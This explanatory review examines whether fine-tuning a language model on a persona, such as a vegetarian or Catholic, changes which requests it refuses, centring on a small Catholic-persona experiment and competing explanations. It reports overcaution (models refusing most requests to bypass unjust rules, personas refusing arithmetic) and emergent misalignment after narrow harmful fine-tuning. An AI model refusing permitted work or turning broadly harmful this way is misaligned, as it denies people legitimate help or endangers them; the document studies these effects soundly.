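# Does fine-tuning a language model on a persona change what it refuses?

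## Persona fine-tuning and refusals: the background

Developers can change how a large language model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Some use fine-tuning to give a model a persona, a consistent character that can be described briefly, such as a cheerful tutor or a devout believer. This training clearly changes how the model answers, but it is less obvious whether it also changes which requests the model refuses.

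Take a concrete case. A developer writes several thousand questions and answers in the voice of a convinced vegetarian. The answers state that killing animals for food is wrong, explain why, and discuss farming, cookery and history in the same spirit. Nowhere in the data does the vegetarian turn anyone away on moral grounds. The developer trains a model on this material, and a user then asks it to help plan a pig roast. Does it help, or does it decline? (One experimenter has put the question in almost exactly this form, with Catholic teaching in place of vegetarianism.)

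The pig roast request is a contrary question, meaning one that someone with the trained worldview would object to helping with. The worldview is the connected set of factual and moral beliefs behind the persona's answers. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. A deflection partly answers the request and then changes the subject, for example by giving only half a menu and then switching to lentil dishes. Careful studies count deflections separately from refusals.

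### How developers build and alter an assistant

Building an assistant takes two phases. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word-sized piece of text) across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The resulting base model only continues text. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model may well follow a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text. The second phase, post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token training to a far smaller set of curated dialogues in which a user asks and an assistant answers well. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model that Šekrst studied, this set came to about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining. Later stages train the model towards answers that human or automated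 raters prefer.

Persona fine-tuning uses the same method with different dialogues. Researchers often leave the model's original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used LoRA adapters to give three small open models 11 personas each, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malevolent ones.

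Prompting takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A system prompt is an instruction at the start of a conversation that applies throughout, such as "You are a vegetarian". Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples into the prompt. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) compare few-shot prompting with fine-tuning in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, using the example of making a model answer concisely. One can show the model a few questions with one-word answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, or train it on similar pairs.

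There may be thousands of replies to read, so researchers commonly use a model judge, a second language model that labels or scores each one. Judges save labour, but they can mislead. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves on one trait close to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples.

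### Where refusals come from

The most obvious source of a model's refusals is direct training, in which developers add harmful requests paired with polite refusals to the fine-tuning data and reward the same behaviour in later stages. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) ranks refusal among the strongest behaviours that models learn in this way. However, some developers train it less heavily than others. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the released chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a test set. Companies do not publish their alignment data, so outsiders cannot tell what produced a given model's refusals.

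This complicates the vegetarian test. If a chat model starts refusing new requests after persona training, the cause may be its earlier refusal training, extended to more requests. The main analysis in *Refuse without Refusal* starts from a base model, which has not been directly trained to refuse.

Leaving out refusal training does not remove every refusal. The web now has many transcripts of chatbots declining requests, and a model trained on them learns how an AI assistant typically replies when someone asks for a bomb recipe. Fine-tuning the model to act as an assistant could then make it refuse, although nobody trained it to. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that base models do refuse harmful requests. It tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions and counted the completions that opened with stock phrases like "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models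 refused 48% of the time on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. As late as 2024, the common view was that base models do not refuse such requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took that view, but it also found that base models already had the internal representation that chat models use to refuse.

Imitation of chatbots explains less of that 48% than one might think, at least for the older models. LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and were often claims of inability or confusion, which are common on the internet. The comments beneath the post describe a further test on Pythia 12B, whose pretraining corpus, the Pile, is older still. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare user-and-assistant format. With an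 added line describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were also claims of inability or confusion.

Šekrst's counts fit this picture. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, so Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, is very unlikely to have learned to refuse from chatbots that used the phrase. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that includes assistant transcripts, and 2,664 times per billion in OLMo 2's fine-tuning mixture. The OLMo base model could speak as an AI in fiction, and 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came in response to fiction prompts, but it seldom spoke as one by default. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she counted self-descriptions, not refusals, so the results do not rule out the imitation account. They do suggest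 that a model learns the character of the refusing chatbot in pretraining, and that fine-tuning is needed to make the model speak as that character by default.

Newer base models are a less clear case. Commenters on the LessWrong post noted that Qwen's developers added synthetic text and instruction data to the pretraining of their next generation of models, and that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's corpus. Some developers go further and deliberately add refusals to the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which the assistant declines and explains why.

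If a persona-trained model refuses to help build a bomb, that is little evidence that the persona changed what it refuses, because the stock chatbot refuses that too. A request for help with a pig roast is a better test question, because few chatbots refuse it.

### From wording to topic to action

Generalisation here means a change in behaviour on questions of a kind absent from the training data. In the narrowest case, only the wording is new. A model fine-tuned on a vegetarian persona has learned to answer "Is it wrong to kill animals for food?", and it gives the same verdict when asked whether people should slaughter livestock. In a broader case, the topic is new but falls under the same worldview, as when the training data covered only meat and the model also objects to horse racing. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) defines generalisation in a way that can be measured.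 Researchers fine-tune a model on prompts from one domain, with answers that show the persona, and then measure how often the persona appears in answers to prompts from another domain.

The horse racing example still requires only an opinion, while the pig roast example requires the model to do something or decline to. This step from stating a belief to acting on it is the hardest of the three to show. Fine-tuning can have effects its designers didn't intend, as in emergent misalignment, where a model that OpenAI had trained on wrong car-repair advice suggested bank robbery to a user short of money. But such effects don't prove that a model will go from stating a belief to acting on it.

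One difficulty is deciding what counts as acting on a belief. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) presented controversial actions to Llama 3.1 8B in two forms. The first was "I want [action]. Is this wrong?", with a request for a yes or no. The second was only "I want [action]." and left the reply open; the judge then counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge. The paper rightly calls the open measure broader than a judgement of moral acceptability, since a model might help with something it would call wrong if asked, or decline for a reason unrelated to morals.

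It is unclear whether a persona must refuse requests that conflict with its values in order to be consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Under this definition, the values stay the same but behaviour can vary, so predicting what a speaker does requires knowing both the persona and the situation. A model trained on a vegetarian persona that condemns meat but still plans a roast has therefore not necessarily dropped the persona. It may have treated the request as a situation in which an assistant should help. A convincing test needs to ask the same questions that conflict with the persona's values before and after training. It also needs to include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has learned nothing specific to vegetarianism.

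Another general reason for doubt is that what models say about themselves is a poor guide to what they do. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' self-reported personality traits with their behaviour in tasks and found agreement near chance for small and mid-sized models, and only sporadic agreement for the strongest. The study of 25 models in which the judges disagreed reached much the same conclusion. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists several studies in which stated values or preferences did predict behaviour in specific settings. Overall, this work makes it seem unlikely that changing what a model says about itself would automatically change what it does, but it doesn't settle the vegetarian case, because it concerns self-descriptions that models already gave, not beliefs that an experimenter had just trained in.

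A closer test used the persona models of Maiya and colleagues. A classifier could tell which of the 11 personas had produced a chat reply, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.86 to 0.95. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, another LessWrong post, applied the same classifier to emails the models wrote while working as agents with tools. The personas were much harder to detect there, with scores between 0.29 and 0.55, though some of the drop may be because the classifier was trained on chat rather than emails.

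### Questionnaires and prompted personas

Early research mostly tested which statements models agree with. In 2022 Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questionnaires for other language models, a collection known as the Model-Written Evaluations. It contains 154 datasets, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), with names such as "subscribes-to-deontology", "interest-in-science" and "anti-LGBTQ-rights". Each dataset has 1,000 items, according to *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Later researchers reused the questionnaires; Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, ran them to check whether their own methods had unwanted side effects on a model's behaviour. Because the questionnaires record only agreement, a high score on deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results,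 does not show whether a model would refuse to help a user break a promise.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) reviews the research on personas assigned by prompt, which grew alongside the questionnaires. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found that a persona in the prompt could shift a model's answers to personality and values questionnaires, raise or lower its accuracy, and make its language more toxic. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found models declining to do arithmetic on the grounds that they were speaking as a physically disabled person.

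Luz de Araujo and Roth then ran the broadest study of the period. They assigned 162 personas to seven models with the line "You are a ...", and compared them with 30 variants of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed refusal rates erratically for almost every model and dataset. On a questionnaire about social attitudes, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider, although the reason it gave, that it could not answer as a real person, applied equally to both. One Gemma model refused 28.73% of prompts as a "black person" and 3% as an "african-american person". These were refusals to play the part or to do the task, so they are weak evidence about whether a model with a persona refuses what that persona would consider wrong.

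Later work on prompted personas has looked directly at harmful requests, and the results depend on the persona. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a "Safety Monitor" prompt raised one model's refusals of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with assigned personas at first followed harmful queries more often than the plain model did, and also refused harmless ones more often. As the conversations went on, their responses to harmful queries became more like the plain model's.

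That drift points to the difference between prompting a persona and training one. A prompt gives the model more text to read but leaves its weights unchanged. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports on a software agent whose system prompt included its assigned identity only on the opening turn. The identity lapsed on the second turn, and even 15 turns of earlier conversation did not sustain it, although in other runs a rich exchange kept the character going for a while. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert says that prompting gets "shockingly far, but not stable".

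Persona fine-tuning is meant to change how a model behaves by default, when no one has told it who to be. Maiya and colleagues tested this by telling their models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models with a persona in the system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant, while the fine-tuned models kept their characters best on average.

Prompting and fine-tuning also give a model different information about a persona. The prompt "You are a vegetarian" names the character, so the model can draw immediately on what its pretraining text associated with vegetarians, including their refusals. Fine-tuning on a vegetarian's answers need not name the character, so the model has to infer a character, or at least a pattern of conduct, from many opinions. A refusal after this kind of fine-tuning is therefore better evidence that the training itself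 had an effect.

In practice the methods are mixed, since fine-tuning data often includes a system prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained the same behaviours under different system messages, then tested the models with and without those messages. The further the training message was from the model's default persona, as measured inside the model, the more the new behaviour was limited to that message. A model trained to behave as a vegetarian under a prompt that calls it one may therefore plan a pig roast without objection when the prompt is removed.

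## Proposed explanations and what each predicts

If the vegetarian model declines to plan the pig roast, there are at least six possible explanations. They predict different results for the same training with another worldview or another mix of data. Researchers devised most of them to explain emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, so applying them to the vegetarian model's refusals takes some extra reasoning. The explanations overlap, and more than one may be true.

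### Persona selection

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate the many people and fictional characters in its training text, because predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person. They treat the assistant that users talk to as another of these characters. On their account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about who the assistant is, and it shifts the model toward characters who would probably have given that answer. The model also picks up those characters' other habits, including ones the fine-tuning data never showed. Marks and colleagues published the account on Anthropic's research blog and claim no originality for it, crediting Andreas (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), among others.

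In the vegetarian case, the training favours characters who think killing animals for food is wrong. If many such characters in the pretraining text would refuse to plan a roast, the model will tend to refuse too.

The account explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Training a model to write insecure code made it broadly harmful, but not when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious coder when nobody wanted the flaws and a merely obedient one when the prompt asked for them.

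*The Persona Selection Model* claims that training leaves a range of possible assistants, each with some probability, rather than one consistent character. The conversation then narrows the range further. The paper does not claim that characters explain everything an assistant does. It suggests that a model making mistakes no human would make is imitating the character badly. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute.

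Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, derive a testable prediction from persona selection. If training selects characters learned in pretraining, it should generalise worse for an outlook that the pretraining text represents poorly. A model trained on such an outlook might do well on questions close to its training data but become unpredictable on others. An invented religion is the extreme case, because no text describes its followers. Persona selection would lose support if training on an invented religion led to refusals as readily as equally thorough training on Catholicism. Even then, a defender could reply that the model had drawn on a generic devout believer.

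### Persona selection as Bayes' rule

Persona selection has a simple mathematical form. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each character after training:

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

The last term is how probable the character was before fine-tuning, and the middle term is how probable the training answers would be if that character had written them. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all characters makes the probabilities add up to one. The chance that the model refuses a question is then an average over characters, weighted by these probabilities:

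P(refusal | question, data) = sum over characters of P(refusal | question, character) × P(character | data)

*R²A* (2026) writes a model's behaviour in nearly the same way, with an integral over hidden persona states instead of a sum.

Suppose, as an invented example, that only two characters are possible, both convinced vegetarians, and that they are equally likely at first. The pliant vegetarian refuses 0.1% of unclear questions and no contrary ones. The firm vegetarian refuses 5% of unclear questions and 90% of contrary ones. The training data contain 50 unclear questions, all answered.

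The pliant vegetarian would answer all 50 with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, and the firm vegetarian would do so with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The firm vegetarian's probability after training is therefore 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.95), or about 7%. Multiplying this by 90% gives a predicted refusal rate on contrary questions of about 7% as well.

If we add ten training examples of declining to answer an unclear question, none of which mentions animals or morals, the predicted refusal rate rises to about 90%. This is because each example is 50 times as likely to come from the firm vegetarian (5% against 0.1%), which makes the firm vegetarian almost certain.

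The answers about animal cruelty make the model a vegetarian but do not affect which kind, because both vegetarians would give them. Adding thousands more would not change the prediction.

The example is useful for showing the direction of the change, but it is too sensitive to be realistic. A single declined question would raise the predicted refusal rate to about 72%, and it would be surprising if one example in thousands had such an effect on a real model.

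There is some evidence that language models do something like Bayesian updating as they process text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to text written in a role it had not been told about. The probability was very low for the opening tokens, but over the next several dozen tokens it rose towards the level assigned by a model that had been told the role. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) likewise argues that trained models maintain and revise probabilities over the hidden sources of the text they process. Both papers concern models whose weights stay fixed, so neither shows that fine-tuning works the same way.

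Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically gave the two sides about even odds. New information about the assistant's character should not change how a user's coin lands, so the training must have had some wider effect. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found a few internal features specific to post-trained models, often related to refusal. If those findings hold, a model may not simply inherit refusal along with a character.

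### Beliefs with practical consequences

A different explanation is that the model acquires the beliefs it is trained to state and then acts on what they imply. *Ethics Based Refusals Without Ethics Based Refusal Training*, the LessWrong post that tested the Catholic version of the pig roast question, calls this "belief-behavior generalization". On this view, the model can refuse to help with a pig roast because it has learned that killing animals for food is wrong, even if it has never read about a vegetarian refusing such a request.

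Some experiments show that training on statements can change how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But that sentence describes the behaviour directly. "Killing animals for food is wrong" doesn't mention assistants, so to refuse help with a roast, the model has to infer both that a roast involves killing an animal and that it shouldn't help other people do wrong. Marks and colleagues also count the Pangolin result as support for persona selection, since the sentence is information about a character.

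The two explanations differ on what limits the effect. If beliefs drive the refusals, the limit is how well the model has learned the doctrine, even an unfamiliar one. Its mistakes should also match its misunderstandings, so a model that wrongly learned that pork is exempt should help with the pig roast but refuse to help with a lamb roast. It would be evidence against the belief explanation if a model stated the rule correctly, agreed when asked that the request broke it, and then helped anyway. However, a tolerant vegetarian might knowingly help a guest cook meat, so the test works best with a doctrine that also forbids helping others to break it.

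### Permission to refuse

*Ethics Based Refusals Without Ethics Based Refusal Training* found that refusals of contrary questions became dependable only when the training data also included non-moral refusals, which decline a question for reasons such as unclear wording or missing information. The author argues that answering even very fragmentary questions suggests an "abnormally agreeable and compliant person", and that someone who never objects to a senseless question is unlikely to object to an immoral one. The example of the two vegetarians above gives a numerical version of this argument. If it is right, the model's need for permission to refuse is a consequence of persona selection.

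Permission could also work more mechanically. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified several internal directions, each linked to a different kind of refusal or non-compliance. Strengthening any of them made the model refuse more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones, an effect the paper compares to a single control knob. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing context. Training a model to say that a question is unclear might therefore increase refusals in general.

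These two versions predict different responses to harmless requests. If the training increased a general tendency to refuse, the model should refuse more of them. If it selected a firmer character, the model should still help as usual when a harmless request is clear. Both versions would be wrong if a base model trained only on answered questions, many of them unclear, then refused most contrary questions.

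Any test of permission also needs to control for response length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few well-behaved examples almost immediately undid emergent misalignment, but most of that effect turned out to come from differences in response length. Refusals tend to be shorter than answers, so adding them to the training data changes the typical length as well as showing the model that it can refuse. Adding equally short, helpful answers to a comparison model's training data would separate the two effects.

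### Broad changes as the easier solution

Many different changes to a model's weights would reproduce the same training examples. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training reaches the general solution more easily. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues supported this with measures of each solution's efficiency and stability.

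Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules, which control how much the weights change at each stage of training. They wanted a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other questions. With 200 or more test questions, the largest gap they found was under five points on a 100-point scale. This is only modest support, because a new schedule changes the course of training but not what the training rewards.

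Other researchers have tried to confine the change directly, for example by penalising drift from the original model or by mixing in safe data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that no method they tested kept the misalignment completely narrow. It also found that training on one selection of 5% of the bad data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%. The ease of the broad solution does not by itself explain this difference, but persona selection could if some examples reveal more about the character than others.

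A narrow solution that was just as quick to learn, as stable and as good a fit would count against this explanation. Its prediction for refusals is less clear. The vegetarian's answers are consistent with a character who won't help with meat, but also with an assistant that voices vegetarian opinions and helps with everything. Nobody has measured which of these is easier to learn. Marks and colleagues suggest that training tends to reuse characters the model already has. That would favour a vegetarian character, but it does not show whether the character would refuse to help with meat.

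### Shared features and word associations

The change might also spread without any character or belief, because the model represents related things in similar ways. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap (this is called superposition), and changing one disturbs its neighbours. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to emergent misalignment. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared the training data with a harmful direction inside the model and found that a shared geometry pushes the model's answers towards harm. A cruder version involves only word associations. If the training answers often put "pig" close to "cruel" and "wrong", a request that mentions a pig may bring out an objection.

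Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give the best evidence that similarity to the training data matters. They took 822 chatbot prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each was from the average training prompt. After harmful fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Switching the training examples between advice and code while keeping their content the same cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also found that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar functional structure.

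Li and colleagues see their results as evidence against persona selection. When they prompted the original models to act evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. However, one of the four models, Olmo, showed nearly the same correlation under the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). Persona selection also allows the character to vary with context, so a model need not be equally harmful everywhere. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that training permanently switches the model to one evil character.

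They are also evidence against the idea that all misaligned models share a single direction. Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

For the vegetarian model, similarity predicts objections that fade as questions get further from the training topics. It does not easily predict refusals, because the nearby training examples all show the model answering. The model would more likely write a roast menu and add a lecture about eating meat. The word-association version of this explanation also predicts mistakes on innocent questions, such as how to treat a sick pig. Word association would be a poor explanation if the model refused to write the roast menu, helped with the sick pig, and also refused a request that conflicted with vegetarianism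 but shared no vocabulary with the training data.

### Erosion of earlier training

Fine-tuning can also overwrite what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If some safety training is lost this way, the model's behaviour may change regardless of what the new data contain. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that even benign fine-tuning weakens a model's alignment somewhat. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

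Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured how much of the change comes from harmful data. They had four model families answer a moral questionnaire in 100 assigned roles, before and after training on either insecure or secure code. The consistency of repeated answers in the same role fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code. They propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, perhaps in addition to selecting a darker one. They note in support that the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when playing a toxic person, while most of the misaligned models rated both highly when answering without a role.

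Erosion is a poor explanation of emergent misalignment as a whole. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) restored a misaligned model's alignment with only a few hundred benign examples, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased its safety training. They also trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers, and a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) produced broad misalignment with examples in the prompt, which leave the weights unchanged.

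Erosion of safety training explains new refusals even less well, since it should make a model refuse less. It matters here mainly as a side effect of fine-tuning. Experimenters should compare a persona-trained model with one given the same amount of training on neutral data, and should ask each contrary question several times, because fine-tuning alone can make answers less consistent.

### Where the predictions differ

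The table compares the explanations' predictions for three tests. The first uses an invented religion, whose believers the model can't have learned about in pretraining. The second uses training data without refusals, to check whether the model needs examples of refusing. The third uses unrelated questions, to check whether the change is specific to the worldview. The predictions for erosion assume a model that has had safety training, since a base model has no safety training to erode.

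| Explanation | Invented religion | Training data without any refusals | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Some refusals, but fewer than for a familiar religion | Few refusals if the data show unclear questions being answered; otherwise it depends on the characters learned in pretraining | Normal help, perhaps in the believer's manner |
| Beliefs with practical consequences | Refusals wherever the model has learned the doctrine correctly | Refusals still appear | Normal help unless the doctrine applies |
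| Permission to refuse | Refusals only if the data include refusals of some kind | Few or no refusals | More refusals of unclear questions, and of harmless ones too if refusal works like a single knob |
| Broad change as the easier solution | Views spread beyond the trained topics; no firm prediction for refusals | No firm prediction for refusals | The believer's views and tone appear in other answers |
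| Shared features or word associations | Objections mainly to questions close to the training data | Objections and lectures more often than refusals | Little change on distant topics, but mistaken objections to innocent questions with similar wording |
| Erosion of earlier training | No new refusals | No new refusals | Fewer refusals of harmful requests, whatever the worldview |

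## Teaching a religion and counting refusals

One experimenter has run versions of all three tests in the table above. The LessWrong post on ethics-based refusals, which is the source of the permission explanation, describes training a small model to answer as a Catholic, and then one to answer as a believer in a made-up religion. Each time, the experimenter counted how often the model refused requests that went against the religion. The training data contained no refusals on religious or moral grounds.

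The author calls the results preliminary and tentative, but the experiment is the most direct test so far of whether training a model on a worldview also produces refusals.

### How the experiment worked

The author wanted to rule out two easy ways for a model to pick up refusals. The first is direct training, which the author avoided by starting from base models. The second is imitating the chatbots in the pretraining text. In the author's experience, even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no ethics training, readily refuses some requests.

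Starting from a base model doesn't remove this second source, so the author chose worldviews that differ from a chatbot's usual outlook. Most chatbots will help someone choose a contraceptive, for example, so a refusal to do so would suggest the influence of Catholicism.

Later work gives another reason to avoid chat models. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 language model configurations to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when they raised no separate safety concern. A safety-trained model might therefore refuse to help a Catholic break a fast simply because doing so breaks a rule.

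The author built three datasets. For the ordinary answers, the author wrote questions with objective answers, on subjects such as maths, geography and history, and had DeepSeek's chat model answer them. The author didn't check the answers but kept most questions easy. None of the answers was a refusal.

The author produced the Catholic answers by telling DeepSeek V3 to reply as a Catholic. Some questions were about moral rules ("Is abortion always wrong?") and some about theology, such as how a just God could send someone to hell. Others, such as one about underrated thinkers of the 13th century, called only for a Catholic's preferences. Some answers reported what the Church teaches, while others stated its teachings as fact, for example that God created the world. The second kind matters because a model trained only on reports of Church teaching might learn about Catholicism without taking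 a Catholic position.

The last dataset consisted of about 320 non-moral refusals, in which the assistant declined because it lacked live information or sensors, or because the question was unclear or too broad. These refusals were surprisingly hard to produce. For example, most chatbots given only the name of a historical figure write a short biography instead of asking what the user wants. The author therefore gave DeepSeek V3 a list of possible reasons for refusing, which made the refusals somewhat formulaic. The author then read them to check that none appealed to harm or to right and wrong.

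The main training mix had 6,000 examples, made up of 2,700 ordinary answers, 2,700 Catholic answers and 600 non-moral refusals. If the non-moral refusals all came from the set of 320, each appeared nearly twice on average. The author used this mix to train a LoRA adapter on a Mistral base model with 12 billion parameters. A comparison model was trained on 6,000 examples split evenly between ordinary and Catholic answers, with no refusals.

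The author then asked the models about 40 questions that someone following Catholic ethics would probably refuse to help with. A model judge labelled each reply as an acceptance, a refusal or a deflection. The author also asked the main model 40 questions of similar form, meant to be unrelated to Catholicism, to check that it had not learned to refuse everything.

### What the Catholic models did

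The main model refused 80% of the contrary questions and 8% of the unrelated ones. The author says that reaching the 80% rate took little adjustment of the training settings, and that refusals also increased in a smaller model with 4 billion parameters.

At least one refusal of an "unrelated" question had a basis in Catholic doctrine. The question was about communism, and the author had forgotten that the Church has specific teachings against it. In its reply the model used the phrase "Catholic AI", which appears nowhere in the training data. There, the assistant called itself an AI mostly in the non-moral refusals, so the model seems to have combined something from two datasets.

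The comparison model, trained without refusals, refused about 17% of the contrary questions and deflected or half-answered another 17%. It usually accepted the user's framing and gave the information, often without mentioning any Catholic objection. Sometimes it tried to give the information while also upholding Catholic teaching. The judge marked one such reply as an acceptance, although the reply clearly supported Catholic moral standards.

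Less Catholic training can't explain the lower rate, since the comparison model saw slightly more Catholic examples than the main one (3,000 against 2,700).

### How much 40 questions can show

With only 40 questions, luck in the choice of questions could move these percentages a good deal. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The simplest formula works badly for small samples and low rates: for 3 refusals out of 40, it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed rate p from n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

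centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For the main result, p is 0.8 and n is 40. The centre is 0.774 and the half-width is 0.121, so the interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other rates, using the whole number of answers closest to each percentage.

| Training data | Questions | Result | Likely count | 95% Wilson interval |
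|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, Catholic answers and non-moral refusals | Contrary | 80% refused | 32 of 40 | 65–90% |
| Ordinary answers, Catholic answers and non-moral refusals | Unrelated | 8% refused | 3 of 40 | 3–20% |
| Ordinary and Catholic answers only | Contrary | 17% refused | 7 of 40 | 9–32% |
| Ordinary and Catholic answers only | Contrary | 17% deflected | 7 of 40 | 9–32% |

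Two differences remain large despite this uncertainty. The main model refused far more contrary questions than unrelated ones. Combining the two Wilson intervals by a standard method (Newcombe's) gives a gap of 53 to 83 percentage points. The main model also refused far more contrary questions than the comparison model did, by 42 to 75 points.

The second gap remains however deflections are counted. If all of the comparison model's deflections counted as refusals and none of the main model's did, their refusal rates would be about 35% and 80%, and the gap would be between 24 and 61 points.

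It is much less certain that the comparison model's 17% reflects Catholic training at all. The post gives no rate for that model on unrelated questions, so the only baseline is the main model's 8%. The gap between those two rates could be between −5 and 25 points. If the comparison model had refused none of 40 unrelated questions, the gap would be between 5 and 32 points, which would be reasonable evidence of a small effect.

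These intervals are calculated as if the questions were a random sample of all the requests a Catholic might object to, but the author picked them. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Repeating the fine-tuning with the examples in a different order might give a different rate, and the post doesn't report how much the rate varies. The two large gaps are wide enough that I would expect to see them again in a repeat, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

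### The missing comparison

The main model's training data differed from ordinary assistant data by including both Catholic answers and non-moral refusals. Separating their effects requires four models, one for each combination of including or omitting them. The post reports refusal rates on contrary questions for two of the four.

| | Non-moral refusals included | No refusals included |
|---|---|---|
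| **Catholic answers included** | 80% | 17% |
| **No Catholic answers** | **Empty: no model reported** | No model reported |

The top row shows that non-moral refusals make a large difference to a model with Catholic training. The left column would show how much Catholic training changes a model that has learned to refuse, but the cell for a model with non-moral refusals and no Catholic answers is empty.

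If that model refused 10% of the contrary questions, Catholic training would account for 70 of the 80 percentage points. If it refused 60%, Catholic training would account for only 20, and the other 60 would come from a general readiness to refuse awkward questions.

The 8% refusal rate on unrelated questions makes the second possibility less likely, since a model that had become more likely to refuse everything should have refused more of them. But it doesn't rule that possibility out, because questions that offend Catholic ethics are likely to involve sensitive subjects, and a model that had merely become more cautious might refuse those but answer the others. A better control would use equally sensitive questions that Catholics don't object to.

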